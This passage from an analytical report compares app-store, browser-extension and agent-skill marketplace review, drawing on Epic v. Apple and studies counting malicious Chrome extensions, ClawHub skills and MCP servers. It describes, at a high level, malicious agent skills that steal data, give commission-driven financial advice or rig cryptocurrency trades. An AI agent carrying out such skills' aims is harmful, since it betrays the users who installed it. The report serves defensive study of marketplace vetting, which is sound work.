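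The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, thought this missed how most attacks work. In her *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), she accepted that attackers usually trick users into giving permission. A fake dating app might ask for access to photos, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. A human reviewer can check that an app matches its description and that its requests make sense, since a tic-tac-toe game, for instance, doesn't need health data.

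This finding supports reviewing agent tools, which also get much of their power from permissions that users grant too easily. But the same standard of review would protect agent users less than phone users, because skills run without the sandbox that limits the damage when a reviewer misses a bad app.

It is less clear how often Apple's reviewers make mistakes. Their former head put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, which the judge considered relatively small. eMarketer's *Tim Cook takes the stand to defend the 'Apple Tax'* reports from the trial that Apple received 100,000 submissions a week. At that volume, a 15% error rate would mean 15,000 wrong decisions a week. The rate is also hard to interpret because it includes good apps wrongly rejected. Even a low error rate wouldn't prove that review catches harmful apps. If 1% of submissions were harmful, a reviewer who approved everything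 would be wrong about harm only 1% of the time.

The judge wrote that rejection rates show "nothing about the error rate", and Epic's examples of scams that had passed review did not persuade her either. Neither side could show how many scams there would have been without review. Apple itself may not have known. Its head of software, Craig Federighi, acknowledged that it had tools for collecting data on malware on Macs but not on iPhones.

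Apple employee Eric Friedman compared the company's app review process to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gun fight", according to techyes' *Apple epic app store policies fortnite trial day 4*. The same article mentions apps that appeared to swindle users but stayed in the store for months after a formal complaint.

A commission gives a store's operator little reason to act quickly against an app that deceives buyers. If an app tricks people into $10,000 of subscriptions, a store that takes a 30% commission collects $3,000 unless the buyers get refunds. This is the conflict in Hua and Spier's model, and it matters less for a free tool that steals passwords, because the store earns nothing from the tool.

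### Whether review needs an exclusive store

Gonzalez Rogers found that distributing apps only through the App Store makes iPhones safer. Thieves would have more chances if there were many stores, because they need only one with weak checks. But she found that Apple could review apps without being their only distributor.

Apple already did something similar on the Mac, with a system called notarization. A developer sends a program to Apple, which scans it and marks it as safe. The developer can then distribute it anywhere, and the Mac warns users about programs without the mark. Apple objected that 110 instances of malware had got past notarization in 2020. The judge replied that this showed the limits of automated scanning, and that Apple could add the kind of human review it uses for iPhone apps.

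This is encouraging for people who want open registries. A trusted reviewer could approve one exact version of a skill, and an agent could check for that approval wherever the user found the skill. Docker's catalogue already comes close to this for servers that run locally, but the approach wouldn't work for remote ones.

### How much of the commission goes on review

Epic's accounting expert estimated that the App Store's operating margin was over 75% in 2018 and 2019. Apple disputed this, but the judge found the estimate reasonable and close to Apple's internal figures.

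The margin sets an upper limit on what review can have cost. On a $100 sale at a 30% commission, Apple collected $30. More than $22.50 of that was profit, leaving less than $7.50 for all the store's costs, including its share of Apple's research and overheads. Review was only one of these costs, so it must have taken a small part of the commission.

A small share of customers paid for the review of nearly all apps. About 80% of apps were free, and their developers paid Apple only $99 a year. Games brought in around 70% of the store's revenue, from less than 10% of its customers. The judge thought that game developers appeared to be subsidising most other developers.

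Apple took its 30% commission rate from the games industry rather than calculating it from the cost of checking apps. It kept that rate as the store grew from 500 apps to about two million.

Apple's reviewers can't have spent long on each submission. Apple promised developers that it would finish half of its reviews within 24 hours and 90% within 48 hours, and said it was doing better than that. Even 1,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week would have had only 24 minutes for each of the 100,000 submissions Apple received weekly. At $60 an hour, reviewing each submission would have cost $24.

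With margins that high, Apple could have afforded to spend much more. The judge similarly thought that extending review to apps sold elsewhere depended on how much Apple chose to spend and how many reviewers it could find. But even a profitable operator has no financial reason to spend more on review than its own potential losses.

In Apple's own surveys, 50% to 62% of iPhone users in most countries called security and privacy an important part of their decision to buy, so a reputation for dangerous apps would reduce Apple's phone sales as well as its commissions. The makers of Claude and ChatGPT could similarly lose subscribers over dangerous tools.

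### The dispute over a separate price for review

Later stages of *Epic v. Apple* nearly put a price on review alone. In 2021 Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying. Apple did so in 2024 but charged up to 27% on those purchases. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on them.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but ruled that a permanent ban on commissions went too far. Its opinion, reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, contains two passages on security that are hard to reconcile. In the first, the judges say they would have accepted, for example, an order banning commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable fee based on its "actual costs" of ensuring security and privacy. A few pages later, they recommend that Apple receive no commission for the security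 and privacy features it offers to external links, but that it be allowed to charge for the necessary costs of handling the links and for some use of its intellectual property.

Epic's founder, Tim Sweeney, read the ruling as allowing a fee for review. *“Reasonably Necessary” External Purchase Fee*, a blog post about the ruling, quotes him saying "several hundred dollars" per submission would be reasonable for apps with their own payment links, because real people at Apple do the work.

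The $300 estimate is generous, since it would buy five hours of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If Apple had charged that much for every submission in 2025, it would have collected $2.7 billion, though Sweeney had only some apps in mind. Epic would gladly pay a few hundred dollars instead of a percentage of Fortnite's sales, but the fee could cost a small developer more than the commission does.

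In August 2026 Apple proposed to charge 15% on most linked purchases, 10% on subscription renewals and some partners' apps, and 5% for small businesses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent* (2026). Apple presents the charge as payment for the value of its platform, not for the cost of handling links. eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases* reports that Apple puts its necessary costs, as the Ninth Circuit defined them, at essentially zero.

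The lower court hasn't set a rate, so Apple still collects nothing on linked purchases. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. The justices will decide only whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that didn't mention the conduct. Their ruling could give Apple more freedom to charge, but it won't show what review costs. The lower court's rate may not either, if the court follows the recommendation to leave security out of it.

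### Pricing the review of agent tools

An agent-tool marketplace could charge for each submission, as Sweeney suggests, or take a commission, as Apple does. Suppose it lists 1,000 tools, developers submit ten versions of each a year, and reviewing a version costs $30. Review would cost $300,000 a year. Suppose also that 80% of the tools are free, as in the App Store, and the other 200 average $10,000 each in annual sales. Either a $30 fee per version or a 15% commission would cover the cost of review.

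| Developer | Pays at $30 per version | Pays at 15% commission |
|---|---|---|
| Free tool, ten versions a year | $300 | $0 |
| Free tool, updated every week | $1,560 | $0 |
| Tool with $10,000 in sales, ten versions a year | $300 | $1,500 |

The fee's one clear advantage is that a thief has to pay it at every attempt. But honest developers also have to pay it for each security fix, so some would put fixes off. Developers of remote servers could avoid it by not submitting their changes.

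The commission suits hobbyists better, but the marketplace may not collect it, because sellers can take payment on their own sites, as those with OpenAI plugins normally do. Apple can lose commission the same way now that developers can link to their own websites, even though it has far more control over iPhones than any operator has over agent tools. If sellers took half of their sales elsewhere, the marketplace in the example would collect only $150,000 and would still have to review all 1,000 tools.

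A flat annual fee, like Apple's $99, is harder to avoid and doesn't penalise updates. In the example, the fee would have to be $300. Agent makers could also keep paying for review out of subscriptions, which has the advantage of charging the users who benefit.

The app stores partly support leaving vetting to operators. Apple and Google check millions of submissions a year, and the trial judge accepted that human review stops attacks that the operating system would miss. But Apple had money for more review and kept it as profit, so a new source of income wouldn't by itself make an operator check more. This is an argument for liability, at least for large companies, but it applies less to a foundation like the one behind ClawHub, which is short of money.

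## What review in free browser-extension stores catches and misses

A browser extension is a third-party program that adds a function to a web browser, such as blocking ads or checking grammar. Extension stores resemble agent-tool marketplaces more closely than phone app stores do. Listing costs almost nothing, the operator takes no commission, and developers can update an extension after it has passed review. Many extensions can also read the pages a user opens, including email and bank pages.

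Google's Chrome Web Store is the largest of these stores. Developers pay a $5 registration fee, according to Chromium Blog (2020), and it was still a one-time $5 in March 2026, according to kihyun-techlog's *How to Publish a Chrome Extension to the Chrome Web Store*. At $60 an hour, the fee pays for five minutes of a reviewer's time, which has to cover every extension and update the developer ever submits. Google introduced the fee to discourage malicious uploads, according to gHacks' *Google Chrome Extensions Gallery Gets Developer Signup Fee*, so it was never meant to fund reviewers, and Google has to pay them out of its other income.

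### What Google checks

Every submission goes through the same review system, however many users the extension has, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*. Reviewers may look more closely at new developers, large code changes and requests for dangerous permissions. Google also forbids obfuscation, or deliberately making code hard to read.

Google's pages differ on how much of the review people do. *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes an automated scan followed by a human check of each extension's images, description and public policies. Depending on the results, reviewers may then examine the code more thoroughly. But *Check on your review status* mentions manual review only "in some instances". Either way, an extension can probably reach users without anyone reading its code closely.

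Google reviews extensions again after listing them. For a minor violation, the developer typically gets 7 to 30 days to fix it. For a more serious one, Google takes the extension out of the store, but installed copies can keep running for several weeks. If Google finds malware, it disables the extension on every device, and users can't turn it back on. No one could disable installed copies of postmark-mcp this way, and they kept copying emails after its removal from npm. Google can disable extensions because it makes the browser as well as running the store. An agent maker with its own directory could build the same control into its agent.

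### What got through between 2020 and 2023

The most detailed study of the store is now a few years old. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used data from ChromeStats, a service that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020. They identified 26,014 "security-noteworthy" extensions:

- 10,426 that Google had removed for containing malware
- 15,404 that Google had removed for breaking its policies
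- 184 with security holes that an attacker could exploit, which an earlier study had found with automated code analysis

The first two groups include only extensions that Google eventually caught, so they can show how late Google was but not how many harmful extensions it never found.

Google removed malicious extensions an average of 380 days after their last update. It removed one, TeleApp, eight and a half years after its last update. Hsu and colleagues call these figures lower bounds on how long the extensions had been harmful, because an extension may have been harmful before its last update. For some extensions, though, the figures could be too high. Older extensions could download code after installation, so they could have turned harmful long after their last update.

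The versions with security holes had been in the store even longer, 1,248 days on average. Two years after the earlier study, at least 78 of the 184 were still listed and had never received an update. They had over 450,000 users.

The 26,014 extensions had about 346 million users, 280 million of them using malware, though these figures count someone with two such extensions twice. Google's malware label also covers some fairly mild behaviour. For example, one group of 863 near-identical extensions mostly showed a wallpaper on each new tab and sent users to a customised search page.

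Users didn't spot the malicious extensions. About half had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for extensions with no known problem. This weakens the argument that reputation will keep operators and developers careful.

Reviewers could have avoided some of the misses with little extra work. Google removed three screenshot extensions for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although all three had the same code and none had changed in the meantime. Comparing code would have led reviewers from the first to the others. Watching repeat offenders more closely would also have helped, since thirty developers each had more than 100 extensions removed for malware.

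### How Google could report less than 1%

In June 2024 Google wrote that less than 1% of that year's installs "were found to include malware". That seems inconsistent with 280 million users of malicious extensions, even given the size of the store. For 280 million to be 1% of installs, people would have had to install extensions 28 billion times in under three years, from a store whose extensions had about 1.6 billion active users in total.

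Timing explains more of the difference. Google's figure covers the first half of 2024, and review may have improved since the years that Hsu and colleagues studied. Google could also count only the malware it had found by June, and in the earlier period it took more than a year on average to find malware. If, for example, 5% of installs in early 2024 contained malware and Google had detected it in a sixth of them by June, Google would have reported 0.8%.

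An extension can also be clean when someone installs it and become harmful through an update. Hsu and colleagues counted users at the time of removal, including those who installed the extension while it was clean, but a count of harmful installs may leave those users out. Both numbers can therefore be right, but Google's offers little reassurance to someone who keeps an extension for years.

### Extensions that Chrome removed and Edge kept

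Microsoft's Edge browser is built on the same software as Chrome, so developers can list almost the same extension in both stores. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, February 2026) reported what happened on Edge after Google removed the Chrome version for malware.

The researchers started with 6,000 pairs of extensions that ChromeStats had matched by name, description and similar details. For the pairs in which Google had removed the Chrome version for malware, they compared the code in the two stores. They then examined the closest matches by hand and confirmed that 13 Edge extensions were malicious. Eleven of these were still available when the study period ended in March 2025, on average 551 days after Google had removed their Chrome versions. They had almost 134,000 users.

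One extension was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it copied the user's Facebook cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, and sent them to an outside server. Its developer updated it twice on Edge after Google had removed it.

In December 2025 the researchers reported the seven extensions that were still listed and still harmful. Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them within a day, so it could evidently recognise the malware once someone pointed it out. Google's malware labels are public, so checking them regularly would have cost Microsoft very little.

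This doesn't prove that Google reviews extensions better than Microsoft does. The researchers began with extensions that Google had caught, and they couldn't run the test in reverse because Microsoft doesn't publish its reasons for removals. Google's labels aren't always reliable either. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions in Chrome's store that had returned after a removal, all of which Google had labelled malware at some point. For seven other pairs, they couldn't confirm anything malicious in the Chrome version. Some of the 280 million users in the earlier study may therefore have had extensions that did them no harm.

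### Why automated detection got worse

In *It's not Easy* (2025), Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues tested whether machine learning could find malicious extensions. They trained three classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. One used the extension's code, one used its metadata (such as the number of files and the words in its description), and one used both. The examples were 7,140 extensions that Google had removed for malware and 63,598 presumed harmless.

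In the first test, the combined classifier labeled 98% of the extensions correctly and caught 95% of the malicious ones. A program that approved every extension would have been right 90% of the time, because 90% of them were harmless, but it would have caught no malicious ones.

That test was easier than the real job, because the researchers had split the examples at random. The classifiers had already seen malware from the same years as the malware they had to find. When the researchers removed all malware from 2023 from the training examples, the classifiers missed most of that year's malware:

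| Classifier | Malware from before 2023 missed | Malware from 2023 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 4% | 54% |
| Code | 6% | 79% |
| Both | 4% | 66% |

The researchers attribute this to concept drift, meaning that the patterns a classifier has learned stop matching what it has to classify. The word "wallpaper" in an extension's summary was the classifier's second most useful clue in 2021 and 2022, but it had dropped out of the top five by 2023. The combined classifier also had difficulty with a new format for Chrome extensions. In 2021, when its training data included no extensions in that format, it caught only 16% of the malicious ones. The next year, after training on a few, it caught 45%.

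The researchers also ran the classifiers on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023. All three classifiers flagged 1,131 of them, 28 of which Google had already removed as malicious by the time of the review. The researchers checked 200 of the rest by hand and confirmed that another 40 were malicious, with 11 million users in total. The other 160 were false alarms or unproven.

Even with that many false alarms, the method looks affordable. Reviews took anywhere from minutes to several hours. If they averaged an hour at $60, the 200 reviews would have cost $12,000, or $300 for each malicious extension found. Google could easily pay that to protect 11 million users.

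But it acted more slowly than Microsoft. The researchers reported the 40 extensions in May 2024. By September 2025, 17 were no longer in the store, developers had updated another 17, and six remained unchanged.

Regular retraining can reduce the effect of drift. Rosenzweig and colleagues got the best return from retraining every month on 15 new extensions, chosen because the classifier was unsure about them. This takes little work, but someone has to keep paying experts to label the examples.

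Buying an existing scanner wouldn't have solved the problem. VirusTotal, which runs files past more than 70 security products, missed 97.6% of the known malicious extensions when the researchers required at least two products to flag an extension. ClawHub also uses VirusTotal, but a language model reads its skills too, so the result may not apply there.

### "Featured" extensions that took users' data

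Google and Microsoft have both marked some extensions as "Featured". Google said its badge went to extensions that followed its technical best practices and met a high standard of design. Users could reasonably take the badge to mean an extension was safe.

Urban VPN Proxy, which promised privacy, had the "Featured" badge, more than six million Chrome users and a rating of 4.7 stars. On 9 July 2025 its publisher released an update that copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, according to Koi Security, the firm that also exposed postmark-mcp. Browsers install extension updates automatically. Koi found the same code in the publisher's other extensions. In total, the code was in eight listings across the two stores, with over eight million users, and seven of those listings had the badge.

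The publisher had disclosed some of this. Its privacy policy said that it collected chatbot conversations and shared them for "marketing analytics purposes", and a setup prompt mentioned the conversations as part of a protection feature. But people who had installed the extension before July never saw the new prompt, and the store page said that the developer didn't sell users' data outside approved uses. Koi argues that Google's reviewers either missed the code or saw it and didn't object. Koi sells software that monitors extensions, so it benefits from the failure, but the policy's wording supports much of its account.

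A second case came to light the same month. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) reports that an extension offering access to several chatbots secretly collected ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations while it had 600,000 users and Google's badge.

Outside researchers found both, and in 2026 they found several other extensions whose badge status is unclear. In July, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had over 1.6 million downloads, after a security firm found hidden code for collecting the addresses of sites people visited. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that the collection was switched off by default. In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described a campaign to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.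 Google pays some of the outside researchers who report threats.

Google is now dropping the badge. Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, says higher standards across the store have made it less meaningful, and encourages developers to treat ratings as the "strongest signal of an extension's quality". Ratings may well show whether an extension works, but they are a poor guide to safety, given what Hsu and colleagues found and Urban VPN's 4.7 stars.

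Google has also tightened its rules. Since August 2026, extensions may collect only data that is strictly necessary for their stated purpose, and developers must tell existing users when they change how they handle data (Walton 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). A VPN doesn't need to read chatbot conversations, so the new limit on collection clearly covers Urban VPN. But Koi points out that Google already banned selling user data to data brokers, so a lack of rules wasn't the main problem.

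### When submissions surged

In 2026 Google had too few reviewers for the number of extensions arriving. Monthly developer registrations had more than doubled in a year, according to *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026), which credits AI with making extensions easier to write. In April, Benz apologised for review delays on behalf of the store's team in *PSA* (2026).

Developers replied that they were waiting up to a month to fix serious bugs. One said a two-week wait had cost their company 12% of its subscription revenue. Several offered to pay for faster review, and one suggested $99 a year. *Petition to change review queue* argued that such payments would also help fund the review team. If 10,000 developers paid $99, Google would collect $990,000, enough for 16,500 hours of review at $60 an hour. Google replied that it had no process for speeding up reviews on request.

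Paying for faster review wouldn't necessarily have made users safer. Many of the developers wanted Google to review popular, established extensions first, which would have moved Urban VPN's harmful update towards the front of the queue.

By August, Google had brought review times back to normal, partly by changing how it prioritised submissions. It also limited each publisher to two extensions by default, though they can ask for more. The limit should do more than a $5 fee to stop someone from uploading hundreds of copies of the same malware, if opening more accounts is difficult.

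### How much of the difference comes from funding

Chrome's store differs from Apple's in several ways besides charging no commission, so the lack of a commission may not be why it lets in malware.

| | Apple's App Store | Chrome Web Store |
|---|---|---|
| What developers pay | $99 a year and usually 15% to 30% of digital sales | $5 once |
| What a harmful program can reach | Little outside its sandbox without the user's permission | With broad permissions, every page the user visits |
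| Changes after approval | Some apps turn fraudulent | Some extensions turn malicious |
| What outsiders can study | Mostly Apple's own totals | Archived code and some reasons for removal |

The last row makes Chrome's store look worse than Apple's. Researchers can download years of Chrome extensions and count the failures, but for Apple they depend largely on what the company publishes. Nobody has measured both stores' error rates in the same way, so it isn't clear that paid review misses less. Apple's review also misses many bad apps, since the company removed nearly 59,000 that turned fraudulent after approval.

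Google could pay for more extension reviewers, since it also runs Google Play, which is funded by commissions. The lack of a commission on extensions may still weaken its incentive, because safer extensions earn it nothing directly. But neither Chrome's nor Edge's store charges a commission, and they still treated the same malicious extensions differently for 551 days on average, so safety also depends partly on whether the operator looks for them.

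Wider permissions probably account for more of the harm than weaker review does. Suppose a commission-funded store misses 10 harmful apps, and each does $1,000 of damage because it is sandboxed. A free store misses 20 harmful extensions, and each does $10,000 of damage because it can read every page. The total is $10,000 in the first store and $200,000 in the second. Weaker review doubles the harm, and wider permissions increase it tenfold.

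Those figures are invented, and the real split is unknown. A fairer test would submit similar harmless imitations of malware to Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, which have the same owner but different funding. Apps and extensions would still have different permissions, so the researchers would have to compare how many imitations passed review rather than how much damage they could do.

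## Whether review can find harmful agent tools, and at what cost

Researchers can download skills and read their code, so several teams have tried to count the harmful ones. Their results range from 0.16% to 49% of the skills examined, mostly because they counted different things. A malicious tool is built to do harm, while a vulnerable tool has a weakness that an attacker could use, though its developer may be honest.

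### How many skills are malicious

The lowest figure comes from the most demanding test. In January 2026 Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Pattern-matching software and a language model flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious.
2. The researchers ran those skills in isolated containers, where 762 did something worrying, such as contacting an undocumented address.
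3. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 0.16%, or about one skill in 630, and it is a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and judged 1.9% to be attacks that the test had missed. At that rate, the whole unconfirmed group would contain about 80 missed attacks. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first step.

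*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security firm Snyk, gives a rate 12 times as high. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and confirmed by hand that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. It didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged, so 1.9% is also a minimum. But the rate could have been very different a month earlier or later, because Snyk looked at ClawHub in early February 2026, during a wave of attacks, and one attacker had produced more than 40 near-identical skills.

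In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace in July and August. A language model read every file, and an agent ran almost every skill. Their system classified 206 skills as malicious and 132 as suspicious, together 5.4% of the total. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were tools for attacking computer systems. Security professionals also use such tools to test their own systems, so a better scanner can't settle whether a marketplace should list them.

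The 5.4% is closer to the share of skills the scanner flagged than to the share that are malicious, because the team hadn't finished checking the flagged skills by hand. Three of the five authors work for the company that built the scanner. The team also read 140 of the skills that the scanner had passed and found nothing malicious. But if only 0.16% of skills are malicious, a random sample of 140 would include at least one just 20% of the time, so the team would probably have found nothing even if the scanner had missed every malicious skill.

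### How many are merely vulnerable or powerful

Liu, Wang and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. Their definition of a vulnerability covers malicious code, careless code and potentially dangerous practices, such as relying on outside software without specifying the version. When they tested their scanner on skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of its findings were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

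They also reported that 5.2% of skills had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". That would be about 1,600 skills, ten times as many as Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious a month later in a larger collection from the same two registries. The scanner rated severity by the type of pattern, without checking what the skill did when it ran. Similarly, Snyk found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of the skills it scanned, seven times the share it confirmed as malicious.

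Pandey and colleagues tried to measure developers' intent separately from what their skills could do. By their measure, 49% of skills carried some risk because of what they could reach or how they were built, regardless of intent. Among the skills with the greatest reach, 1,306 showed no sign of bad intent and 315 did. A skill that uploads sales reports to a company's server and one that steals those reports both need a password and a network connection. An operator that looked only for malice would pass all 1,306, although any of them could do serious damage if its developer made a mistake.

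A skill's context can help distinguish harmful skills from harmless ones. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. ClawHub's scanners had flagged 36% to 42% of the skills they checked, while those on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel, had flagged 4% to 14%. The researchers then took skills that two scanners had both flagged and gave a language model part of the GitHub project each skill belonged to. A skill that deletes cloud servers looks alarming by itself but normal in a project for managing cloud servers.

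With that context, only 15 of the 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. These figures exclude ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub project to examine. Two reviewers looked at 18 of the flagged projects and considered all of them harmless. But the same developer usually writes both the skill and the project, so a match between them is weaker evidence than an independent opinion.

| Study | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Result |
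|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious skills, confirmed by running and reading them | 157 (0.16%) |
| Snyk's report | 3,984 | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Automated verdicts of malicious or suspicious | 338 (5.4%) |
| Snyk's report | 3,984 | At least one critical problem | 534 (13.4%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 8,126 (26.1%) |
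| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Some risk, whatever the intent | 3,089 (49%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887, all flagged | Still suspicious once the project is considered | 15 (0.52%) |

Even the same scanner can flag very different shares of a marketplace's skills at different times. Holzbauer and colleagues found in March 2026 that VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had finished checking. Koc, Rivera and colleagues reported in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) that the share was 8% by the end of May. Neither paper explains the drop, though the number of skills on ClawHub had roughly quadrupled and VirusTotal may have changed its methods.

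### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills are so rare that even a good scanner will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among the 98,380 skills, it would catch 149 of the 157 malicious ones and wrongly flag 4,911 harmless ones. Only 2.9% of its alarms would be real. Checking every alarm would take a person about 1,265 hours, at 15 minutes each.

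The cost of review depends almost entirely on how many harmless skills the scanner flags. Throughout the table, the scanner catches 95% of the 157 harmful skills and reviewers earn $60 an hour. Catching all 157 would add only eight flagged skills, or two hours of review.

| Harmless skills wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of checking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
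| 40% | 39,289 | 0.4% | 9,860 | $592,000 |
| 5% | 4,911 | 2.9% | 1,265 | $75,900 |
| 1% | 982 | 13% | 283 | $17,000 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 60% | 62 | $3,700 |

The measured rates are close to the invented ones. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the first step flagged about 4.2% of the skills that weren't later confirmed as malicious, and 3.7% of all the skills it flagged were malicious. Running the flagged skills cut the cases for human review from 4,287 to 762, of which 21% were malicious. At 15 minutes a case, that saves about 880 hours of review, while the whole automated process took about 72 hours on one large server.

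Accuracy figures from test sets can badly mislead an operator for the same reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested their combined method on 300 skills, half of them malicious, and report that 99.6% of the skills it flagged were malicious. In the registries, only 21% of the skills that reached the reviewers were malicious. The cutoffs behind the two figures may differ, but the rarity of malicious skills in the registries would produce a large gap anyway.

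Snyk reports that its scanner's most serious alarms flagged 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. The detection rate is biased upward because Snyk had used the same scanner to find those malicious skills. With only 100 popular skills tested, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 false alarms among 98,380 skills.

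### Why scanners disagree

An operator that acted only when several scanners agreed, to cut false alarms, would miss most of the malicious skills on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but in 82% of those cases the other two found no problem.

The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects malware in the files that come with a skill, and it flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub's system finally rated malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses how much power a skill's instructions grant. It flagged 75% of the skills rated suspicious but only 7% of those rated malicious. It also flagged a third of the skills that ClawHub rated clean, including one whose stated purpose is to handle health data. For about a quarter of the malicious verdicts, none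 of the three scanners had flagged the skill, and ClawHub's system relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from.

Holzbauer and colleagues found the same pattern on skills.sh. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all checked, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

None of this establishes which scanner is right, because ClawHub's final verdicts also come from AI, and Koc and colleagues haven't published human verdicts to compare them with. People would also disagree about some of the cases they describe. ClawHub's system rated a television remote control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer as suspicious because the skill accepted commands through channels that its description barely mentioned. It rated another skill as malicious for helping agents get past websites' defences against bots, though this may not harm the person who installs the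 skill.

### What AI reviewers get wrong

*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, gives the clearest picture of the mistakes AI reviewers make. It examined more than 19,000 open-source MCP servers to find exploitable weaknesses, not to identify malicious servers.

An AI agent built on Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. The same model, when asked to remove its mistakes, kept just over 15,000. A second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed a random 2,287 of those and kept 438. People checked all 438 and confirmed 93, which is 21% of what the second agent kept and 4% of the sample.

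The Gemini agent had reported every possible problem as a vulnerability, despite instructions not to. The 345 mistakes that remained after Claude's check were mostly of two kinds. In 56% of the 438 cases, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it might warn that an attacker could change a database through a server that already allowed its users to do that. In another 17%, the agent reported that the server didn't check who was using it. Most MCP servers don't, and the researchers had told the agent to disregard this.

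So a person still has to work out what a server is for, who can reach it and whether a weakness lets an attacker do anything they couldn't already do. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but some of the answers aren't in the code. For instance, whether outsiders can reach a server depends on how its user set it up.

Someone should also check a sample of what the AI rejects. Nobody checked the 1,849 cases that the Claude agent rejected, which is the main reason the researchers' estimate is so wide, at 600 to 1,650 exploitable servers. Their central figure of about 770 also looks too high, because they multiplied the number of servers by 4.1%, which is the share of reported vulnerabilities that were real. Applying that share to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 vulnerabilities, some of which may be in the same server.

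### ClawHub before and after scanning

Because ClawHub began scanning only in February 2026, its record is the nearest thing to a test of what cheap screening achieves.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February, reported hundreds of actively malicious skills on ClawHub. According to the security firm Socket, VirusTotal had analysed 3,016 skills and traced 314 malicious ones to a single publisher. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, and later raised its count to 824 as ClawHub grew. Eight of the 76 malicious skills Snyk found were still available when it published its report on 5 February. The Decoder reports that OpenClaw partnered with VirusTotal after these discoveries.

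Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for what was still getting through between February and May. It found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for financial traders and installed programs that steal data from Macs.
- One delivered similar malware. Another security firm had exposed it publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.
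- One claimed to give impartial financial advice and steered users to products that paid its publisher a commission.
- One had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency, so that its publisher could buy a new token before them at the lowest price.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. It had the least excuse for missing the one exposed in March, which had already been in the news. The last two are harder for any malware scanner to catch because they do harm through bad advice and an unfair deal.

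At the end of May, ClawHub's system rated 0.3% of skills malicious, compared with the 12% Koi found in February. The difference probably overstates the improvement, because OpenClaw had removed the skills from the early attacks, the marketplace had grown to more than 20 times the size of Koi's sample, and the 0.3% includes only what the system caught. Unit 42 found five malicious skills but doesn't report how many it examined, so we can't calculate a rate from its results. Scanning has probably stopped most of the mass uploads, but it flagged neither of the two fake trading assistants, which closely followed a template that attackers had used for more than 300 skills in the first wave.

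Later reports show the problem spreading beyond ClawHub. In August Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. According to TechRadar, one family of them on skills.sh had 1.7 million installs, though that figure may include several installs by the same person. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one had to delete it themselves.

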